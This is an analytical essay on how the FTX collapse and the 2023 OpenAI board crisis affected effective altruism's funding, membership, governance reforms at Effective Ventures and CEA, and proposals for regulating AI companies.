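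Open Philanthropy decided to try to double its spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, and it cut its donations to GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year, partly because FTX had left so many good projects without a funder. The cut had other causes, including GiveWell's success in raising money from other donors. Still, FTX's failure may have harmed people in poor countries who had nothing to do with AI.

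In early 2022 Open Philanthropy hoped to triple its giving, from about $400 million in 2021 to about $1.2 billion in 2025. It set that target before its own losses and FTX's, and it almost reached it. Now called Coefficient Giving, it directed over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from other donors.

Grants to other causes also fell. Jacco Rubens's *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* (2025) adds up the published grants of the movement's large funders. One reader calculated from it that longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024, global health grants by 9% and animal welfare grants by 23%. If FTX had been the main cause, longtermist grants should have fallen much further than animal welfare grants, which were outside the Future Fund's remit. Rubens first thought giving had declined steadily since FTX, but changed his mind after including more funders, such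 as Founders Pledge and Longview. His figures for 2025 are even less reliable, because Open Philanthropy's public database may have been missing up to half of its spending on catastrophic risks.

The falls in the movement's membership figures have more possible explanations. Publicity for MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* raised interest in autumn 2022, which makes later declines look larger. Until July 2022 the movement's home page usually got between 10,000 and 20,000 views a month. It got about 50,000 in October, after the book came out, and nearly twice that in November, when many visitors were presumably reading about FTX. A comparison of mid-2023 with October 2022 therefore includes the end of the book's publicity as well as the effect of the scandal. The newsletter figures avoid most of this problem because they compare 2023 with an average that goes back to 2020.

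FTX had also paid for a lot of outreach. Conference organisers had less money for travel in 2023, and the Berlin conference had a smaller budget and had to limit attendance, though nobody has confirmed that FTX was the reason. Under the first baseline, the members this outreach would have brought in count as a loss. Under the second, the growth FTX paid for in 2022 was a temporary gain, and the movement went back to its earlier path.

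The effects of the other scandals of early 2023 are the hardest to separate from those of FTX. Nick Bostrom's offensive email was decades old, and the sexual misconduct case would have been serious in any year, but both probably got more attention because the press was already looking at effective altruists.

The purchase of Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, was another embarrassment, and it owed more to FTX. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for it. Berger wrote that when the proposal arrived, FTX's huge commitments made money look plentiful, which lowered Open Philanthropy's standards. If FTX had never funded effective altruists, they might not have bought the building. Critics could mock it as a castle, and Berger thought it became a symbol of hypocrisy that harmed people who had nothing to do with the decision. Open Philanthropy later asked Effective Ventures to sell it.

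### What altruists gained in the same months

In the year after FTX failed, governments took the risk of losing control of AI more seriously than ever before. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. In April the British government promised £100 million (about $125 million) for a taskforce on advanced AI, more than the $76 million that McAleese estimates Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund together spent on AI safety that year.

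In May the Center for AI Safety published a short statement, signed by many leading AI researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority". That autumn the White House issued an executive order on AI, and Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit and turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The United States and Japan set up their own institutes.

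FTX's failure did little to hold back the groups behind the two public appeals. The Future of Life Institute had received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, so it did not need Bankman-Fried's money. The Center for AI Safety had taken FTX money, but Open Philanthropy gave it $4 million in April 2023, the month before it published its statement.

Berger argued that without Open Philanthropy's grants since 2015, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help, and policymakers would have been slower to act. He runs Open Philanthropy, so he has an interest in crediting it, though he called its role in the year's events "sometimes modest". But the timing supports his argument. By the time ChatGPT made politicians want advice about AI, effective altruists had spent years paying people to become experts, and those experts kept their knowledge and contacts after FTX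 went bankrupt.

Effective altruists might have gained even more influence in 2023 without the FTX scandal, but there is no way to measure this. Berger reported that the media had become curious and sceptical about Open Philanthropy's influence over the debate. He thought this was an understandable result of the sudden interest in AI, so it would probably have happened without FTX.

### A bigger field and a smaller share

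The number of people working full-time on AI safety also kept growing, from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, according to rough counts of staff at the field's organisations. Technical researchers doubled from about 300 to 600, and people in policy, governance and advocacy rose from 100 to 500.

A projection from September 2022, two months before FTX's bankruptcy, put the field at 484 technical staff in 2025. A later list counted about 620, 28% more. That list may be more thorough, and both leave out many academics and Chinese groups, so the extra growth may not be real. But it would be very hard to argue from these figures that FTX's collapse made the field smaller than expected.

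Estimates in the *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a list of the field's donors, suggest that funding grew from about $550 million in 2025 to about $1.8 billion in 2026, though these sums include some double counting. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, about eleven times McAleese's estimate of what the Future Fund gave the field between February and August 2022.

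But altruists do not control all of the new money. Coefficient Giving's share of the listed funding falls from nearly three-quarters in 2025 to just over half in 2026. The share from funders with no clear link to the movement rises from about 2% to about 15%, mostly because the compiler expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million. Some of that will go to biosecurity, cybersecurity and protecting young people, so it isn't all AI safety as altruists understand it. The list also excludes government funding. About 135 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count worked for the British institute, its American counterpart or the EU's AI Office, none of which existed when FTX failed.

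Effective altruists can have more influence on AI than they had in 2022 and still have a smaller share of the total. In research, the amount of influence they have matters more, because a good paper is just as useful when other people publish too. Share matters more when the number of places is fixed, as with seats on a board or meetings with a minister. There, each new lobbyist, official or company with a view on AI reduces altruists' influence, and this would have happened even if Bankman-Fried had not committed fraud.

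### The baseline for the OpenAI board

OpenAI's board had a fixed number of votes, so the right baseline is what would have happened if the directors had not fired Altman in November 2023. Toner and McCauley would have kept their seats for a while, but they would have held two of nine votes if Altman's allies had filled the three vacancies. The firing therefore turned a likely decline in influence on the board into a sudden and complete loss that lasted almost three years.

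The altruists' own choices explain much more of this loss than of the FTX loss, and the baseline explains much less, because the board could not have fired Altman without both women's votes.

### How large was the cost?

Matt Reardon, a former adviser at 80,000 Hours, makes the best case that FTX did lasting damage. He argues that effective altruism's retreat after the scandal left the movement smaller and less able to recover. AI safety was already becoming more professional, and more effective altruists were concluding that AI mattered more than any other cause. He thinks that after FTX, presenting AI safety as an ordinary profession went from an experiment to "the only lifeboat in a storm".

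He worries that this harms recruitment. Most of the leaders he admires came to the field by asking how to do the most good, and developed their own view of the world along the way. An organisation that avoids the name "effective altruism" and advertises a well-defined research job may hire competent people, but he doubts it will find many who want to take responsibility for the whole problem.

The staff counts can't yet show whether the scandal deprived the movement of its next generation of leaders, because someone who would have discovered effective altruism at university in 2023 would only now be starting a career. Evidence of such a loss may not appear until the 2030s.

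Reardon's account also gives some reasons to think the damage was smaller. Both trends began before FTX, so some of the change would have happened anyway. One reader who does not work on AI still held the movement's values, but got less out of its conferences and found fewer grants that suited her work. She blamed the growing focus on AI rather than the scandal.

Other evidence points to little damage. AI safety has more staff than the 2022 projection, and about six times as much money from its largest donor in 2026 as in 2024. CEA's programmes were growing again by 2025. These gains owe a lot to the AI boom, so the scandal may still have done harm, but it did not stop the field from growing.

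The evidence for a small financial loss is much stronger. Estimating a very large loss requires assuming that Bankman-Fried could have kept giving away a fortune that was partly his customers' money. The loss still hurt in 2023 and 2024, when good projects went unfunded while governments were deciding what to do about AI.

Reardon could well be right about people, though he may be blaming FTX for a change that AI's success was already causing. The movement can also now expect more rich donors. Coefficient Giving is preparing for a possible wave of new philanthropy, and Reardon expects much of it to come from Anthropic, whose founders have promised to give away most of their wealth. If they do, AI safety may get, several years late, the tens of billions that Open Philanthropy once expected from FTX.

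## What did altruists change afterwards?

If Anthropic's founders give their wealth away, some of it will reach organisations unlike those that took Bankman-Fried's money. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of CEA and 80,000 Hours, rebuilt its management after FTX failed and then began to break itself up. Its leaders said much less about why they had trusted Bankman-Fried. After the OpenAI crisis, altruists mainly changed what they asked of others. They stopped expecting a board to restrain an AI company and called for laws and outside inspectors.

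### The inquiry and the warnings

Effective Ventures hired the law firm Mintz shortly after the collapse to investigate its relationship with FTX. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents before finishing in September 2023. That December Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that any trustee, employee or project leader knew of the fraud. Jason Halperin, who led the investigation, confirmed this in a reply to the announcement. He had spent 11 years as a prosecutor in the office that brought the case against Bankman-Fried.

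Effective Ventures published nothing else from the investigation. It said publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and waive legal privilege, which protects communications between lawyers and clients. The finding is credible, but few people had made the accusation it addresses. Critics mostly wanted to know whether the movement's leaders had ignored signs that Bankman-Fried was dishonest.

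TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* had reported many such signs in March 2023. In April 2018, four executives at his trading firm, Alameda, asked him to resign. In a planning document, they accused him of misreporting numbers and predicted that he would "lie, and distort the truth for his own gain". He refused, and the management team left with about half of the 30 staff. Several people, including Tara Mac Aulay, who had co-founded Alameda after running CEA, warned MacAskill, Beckstead and Karnofsky about him, according to four people who knew of the conversations. In an email TIME reviewed, someone complained that MacAskill had dismissed these worries as "rumor".

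Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* reported that CEA's trustees considered allegations about Bankman-Fried's business practices that year. They took no action, and he stayed on CEA's board until 2019. Beckstead later ran Bankman-Fried's foundation. In 2022, when Bankman-Fried was interested in buying Twitter, Elon Musk asked MacAskill whether he vouched for him, and MacAskill replied, "Very much so!"

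Nobody who raised concerns about Sam Bankman-Fried in 2018 warned of a crime, and prosecutors dated the fraud from 2019. In *Some comments on the recent FTX TIME article*, a former Alameda employee pointed out that colleagues who quit before FTX existed could not have known first-hand about its improper dealings with Alameda. But they knew that Bankman-Fried had concealed things from his partners, which was reason enough not to vouch for him.

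In April 2024, MacAskill said the complaints he had heard were about poor management and too much appetite for risk, while TIME's sources said they had questioned Bankman-Fried's honesty. *We need an independent investigation into how EA leadership*, a forum post from July 2024, set out this and other discrepancies. The most troubling concerned a private Slack group for the movement's leaders, where, according to the *New Yorker*, someone wrote in July 2022 that a government official was investigating Bankman-Fried for a crime, and called him a "major PR vulnerability". Twenty months after the bankruptcy, no leader had said publicly what the group did about it. MacAskill said he did not recall seeing the message.

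Rebecca Kagan, who resigned from the board of Effective Ventures in 2023, wrote that some leaders had ignored warning signs, promoted Bankman-Fried as a good person, and "then were uninterested in reforms or investigations". A reader who had talked to some of the people involved doubted that many other trustees agreed with her and guessed that most had left because they were exhausted.

In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* (2024), Zachary Robinson argued against the public inquiry that Kagan and others wanted. He had taken over the American charity in January 2023 and later became CEA's chief executive. He thought an investigator would need private information from people with legal or reputational reasons to refuse, and would have to promise them anonymity. A report based on anonymous sources would do little to restore trust. He also thought no investigator would convince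 everyone, because sceptics would not believe an insider and altruists would not be persuaded by an outsider. The Mintz investigation and related work had already cost more than $750,000 in legal fees.

These are good objections to a full inquiry, but they are much weaker against a short account of who read the Slack warning and what they did next. The members of the group could write that account themselves.

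The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, also investigated the British charity. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the result that May as a finding of no wrongdoing. Amy Spiller, the commission's head of investigations, was satisfied that the trustees had quickly protected the charity's assets and dealt with conflicts of interest. Her staff examined how well the trustees protected their charity, so the result does not settle whether the movement's leaders should have distrusted Bankman-Fried.

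### Rebuilding Effective Ventures, then breaking it up

By 2022 Effective Ventures housed about a dozen projects with a combined budget of more than $100 million, but neither of its two charities had a chief executive. Volunteer trustees made the main decisions. Some projects had even spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid. Robinson described the main changes:

| Before the collapse | Change | Evidence that it helped |
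|---|---|---|
| Seven trustees made the executive decisions | Each charity hired a chief executive | Two people could decide what had taken seven |
| Trustees rarely discussed conflicts of interest | Trustees declare conflicts whenever they vote | Trustees often step aside even when the rules don't require it |
| Projects could spend promised money | New spending rules and minimum reserves | No figures; auditors still wanted improvements in 2024 |
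| Whistleblowing policy lacked clear procedures | Named contacts and anonymous forms that go to the boards | No figures on use |
| Little sign of active checks on donors | Background checks on anyone likely to give more than $50,000 | One project decided not to approach a donor |

Every Effective Ventures trustee who served at the time of the collapse has since left. Robinson presented this in the *Washington Post* as part of reforming the charity's governance. That description is generous, since Kagan resigned because she thought the charity was not reforming, and others left because of burnout, a misconduct claim, or ties to FTX that kept them out of too many decisions. Oliver Habryka said he had asked repeatedly and knew of no staff member who had lost a job over FTX. The new trustees may still be better at the work, because the charity now looks for experience of running organisations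 more than a background in philosophy.

After the collapse, Effective Ventures followed its lawyers' advice and made staff and trustees seek approval before saying anything public about FTX. It loosened the rule only gradually. MacAskill tried many times to publish something, but the lawyers strongly advised the charity not to let him. Robinson thinks the policy made it much harder for the community to understand what had happened and reduced trust in leaders. He is still unsure whether it was a mistake, since it may have prevented lawsuits. He advises other organisations to learn how legal privilege works before a crisis.

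The background checks would probably not have stopped Bankman-Fried. They rely on a commercial database of legal cases and reported misconduct, and he had no such record in early 2022. Robinson accepts this, and thinks only a financial audit by experts could have uncovered the fraud. More relevantly, Effective Ventures now gives more weight to a donor's character, even without evidence of a crime, and keeps a list of people whose money it won't take. This could have ruled out Bankman-Fried as a donor, but only if the leaders who heard the complaints from Alameda had believed them.

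It was also nobody's job to investigate him. The reader who had talked to the people involved thought no group outside FTX would have taken responsibility for spending $60,000 or more on checking the company. Open Philanthropy did not consider this its job, and CEA was taking FTX's money. The reader also doubted that anyone had investigated Dustin Moskovitz that thoroughly.

In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that all its projects would become independent. Most of them wanted to leave. A legal claim against one project had put the others at risk, and a few volunteers could not properly supervise a dozen organisations. Giving What We Can completed its separation on 31 August 2024, and 80,000 Hours has also become independent. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced its departure in January 2024 in *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures*. In early 2026 it was the last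 project still in Effective Ventures, and it hoped to leave by the middle of the year.

The separation should limit the damage from another scandal, because a bankruptcy estate could no longer threaten a dozen projects by suing their shared parent. It does much less to bring in new people. 80,000 Hours' new board includes CEA's chief operating officer and an Open Philanthropy staff member. Robinson ran CEA and Effective Ventures' American charity at the same time because the charity could not find anyone else suitable. Open Philanthropy paid for CEA to become independent, according to Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Spinout Costs*.

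### The search for other donors

CEA wanted the movement to depend less on a single funder and made finding new money one of its main aims for 2025 and 2026. It merged with EA Funds in July 2025 and hired Loic Watine, a senior manager from the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, to run EA Funds from January 2026. The Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. CEA left the other funds in "maintenance mode" until it could find people to lead them. These included the Long-Term Future Fund, the main pooled fund for AI safety, at a time when interest in AI was booming.

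Open Philanthropy has had more success. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, a name that reflects its hope of multiplying the good its donors do. It presented the new name as part of a shift from serving mainly Moskovitz and Tuna to working with many donors, and its stated reasons did not include effective altruism's reputation. Nearly four-fifths of the money it directed in 2025 still came from the couple. Its share of AI safety funding is falling, but mostly because others are giving more.

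Relying on one donor affects how well the movement can investigate itself. The reader who doubted Kagan's support also noted that CEA gets most of its money from Open Philanthropy, and that the movement had no other strong source of money for a serious investigation into FTX. Such an investigation would have had to examine Karnofsky, one of the people TIME named, who was Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive when FTX failed.

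Anthropic's founders and staff are the most likely source of new large-scale funding. Reardon sees a parallel with 2022, when the movement was also excited about a fast-growing company whose founder had promised to give away his wealth. He notes that people worry about an AI bubble now, as they did about a crypto bubble then. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so a fall in its value could hurt both of the movement's main sources of money at once. In 2021, 80,000 Hours gave a similar warning about Facebook and FTX.

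Money from Anthropic could also change what altruists are willing to say. Michael Dickens, an altruist, feared that if the company's money came to dominate, so would its views on AI, which he considers reckless. Another altruist was not convinced that Anthropic already led the movement, because its jobs are a tiny share of those 80,000 Hours recommends.

### Dropping the name

Nearly a third of the members surveyed a year after FTX failed had stopped using the name "effective altruism" but still supported its ideas. Many now call themselves "EA-adjacent". Organisations have changed too. The research group Forethought, where MacAskill works, was once the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research and paid doctoral students to study how to do the most good. It now works on the transition to AI systems far more capable than people.

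Anthropic's leaders also distance themselves from effective altruism. Its president, Daniela Amodei, who is married to Karnofsky, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term and had the impression that it was outdated. Reardon complains that the company "hems and haws" about its relationship to the movement's ideas.

CEA decided to defend the name. Its board had been open to a different direction while looking for a new chief executive, but Robinson chose to keep organising around the movement's principles rather than any one cause. To improve what it called the EA brand, CEA then redesigned the movement's website, published stories about individual members and began to train spokespeople, though it cut back on spokespeople because managing them took too much time. It also published an April Fools' post mocking people who call themselves "adjacent". The job candidate who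 had been reluctant to have effective altruism on her CV applied because of the post.

In May 2026 hbesceli (2026), a former CEA employee, objected in *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* that FTX was "a trust problem, not just a brand problem". The movement's leaders had supported Bankman-Fried's rise within it, so hbesceli thought members who lost trust in those leaders were at least partly right to do so. Better communication can correct a false impression, but people with good reason for distrust need to see better governance, more openness and more accountability. The essay also questioned CEA's goal of "honest and positive messaging", since some true and important facts about the movement are not positive.

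The essay called Robinson's account of the reforms at Effective Ventures valuable work of this kind, but argued that CEA put growth ahead of such work. Readers most strongly criticized its claim that the movement was dying. Arden Koehler, a longstanding member, thought the movement had gone through a quiet period after FTX and then recovered. She said experienced people used the forum less but still worked on and donated to important causes.

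Some readers also defended CEA's positive tone. Félix Dorn, who works in communications, saw no point in telling newcomers about the movement's faults before they knew whether it could help them do good. Shelby McIntyre, who had worked at CEA for eight months, thought that there had been one bad actor and people should move on, though she had seen how badly the scandal shook her colleagues. Jessica McCurdy, CEA's head of growth, discussed only growth in her reply. She argued that asking how to do good helps nobody unless people act on the answer, and invited evidence that CEA's work was harming the community.

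The critic has the better argument on FTX. Even Tristan Katz, who rejected nearly everything else in the essay, agreed that leaders should have done more to hold people accountable. The evidence that the movement is dying is mostly impressions and a Twitter poll, and CEA's growth figures count against it. But even if CEA attracts thousands of newcomers with a better website, they can still read in TIME that MacAskill had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried.

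Reardon also wants experienced altruists to stand up for the movement, but he doesn't think they have much to apologise for. He blames its decline mostly on members who accepted the critics' story and were too ashamed to argue back, and he has started a project to revive its in-person communities. The attacks of autumn 2026 support part of his case. Commentators linked METR, Redwood Research and Coefficient Giving to effective altruism through their grants, staff and old forum accounts, although none of them has the term in its name. Avoiding the label did not hide these connections, and made it easier for opponents to present public information as a secret. But using the name proudly would still not explain what leaders did with the warnings.

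### Rules instead of boards

Jaan Tallinn warned against voluntary governance while Altman's return was still being negotiated. He told Semafor he was still confused about what had happened, but noted that traders on a prediction market now considered it bad for AI risk.

Toner and McCauley came to share his view of what their article in *The Economist* called an "experiment in self-governance", according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Toner has since explained why, telling Swiss radio in SRF's *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI* that the release of ChatGPT had set off a "race to the bottom", in which rivals such as Google skipped internal safety procedures to catch up. In September 2026, she said in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026) that all the leading companies claim to want to build AI the right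 way, but questioned whether the public can trust them with a competitor "breathing down their neck". She approved of OpenAI's decision to delay its latest model.

If competition is the main problem, a more honest chief executive would have helped less than the directors hoped in 2023. Asked in November 2026 whether she would fire Altman again, Toner answered "of course" and said the directors had known that firing him would be painful, according to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026). But she added that people are in a bad position if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy.

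She mainly proposes that companies should have to disclose what they are doing, how they make decisions and what risks they see. She also wants them to let independent auditors test their systems and check whether the companies do what they claim. California's 2025 law partly covers the first proposal by requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans. METR's investigation of Anthropic is an example of the second, but it took place because Anthropic invited METR. A company can stop cooperating with an evaluator it invited if the findings become damaging, and Tallinn saw the same weakness in OpenAI's board.

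Supporters of regulation also want to protect whistleblowers, and the secrecy around Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots shows why. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts. The California law forbids large developers from punishing safety staff who report catastrophic dangers, and requires an internal channel for anonymous reports. The law might not have helped Sutskever or Murati, because their complaints were mostly that Altman had lied to colleagues.

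Congress has not made any of this a national requirement. Toner was more hopeful after the November 2026 elections, when she said that the AI industry's spending against candidates who favoured regulation "did not work very well". She also thought congressional advisers knew more about AI than people assumed.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic described a different way of controlling an AI company in September 2023, two months before OpenAI's board fired Altman. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of the directors, rising in stages to a majority. Christiano and Robinson were among the first five trustees, so people close to effective altruism had a role at Anthropic when Toner and McCauley lost theirs at OpenAI. Christiano left in 2024 to work for the government.

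The Trust avoids some of the weaknesses of OpenAI's old structure. The trustees do not run the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive themselves. They can only appoint directors who might do so. Shareholders choose the other directors, so investors would probably hear about a serious dispute before the public did, unlike Microsoft in 2023.

Critics doubt that the Trust could resist Anthropic's owners. In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety policies, pointed out on LessWrong that Anthropic had not published the Trust's full rules, and that a large enough majority of shareholders could change them without the trustees' consent. If that provision survived Anthropic's IPO, the founders' 50.1% of the votes on general matters could supply much of the required majority.

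The Trust also does not protect directors from the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. Anthropic's employees own shares too, and rival companies would be eager to hire them. If directors chosen by the Trust dismissed Dario Amodei, his staff could threaten to leave, as Altman's did.
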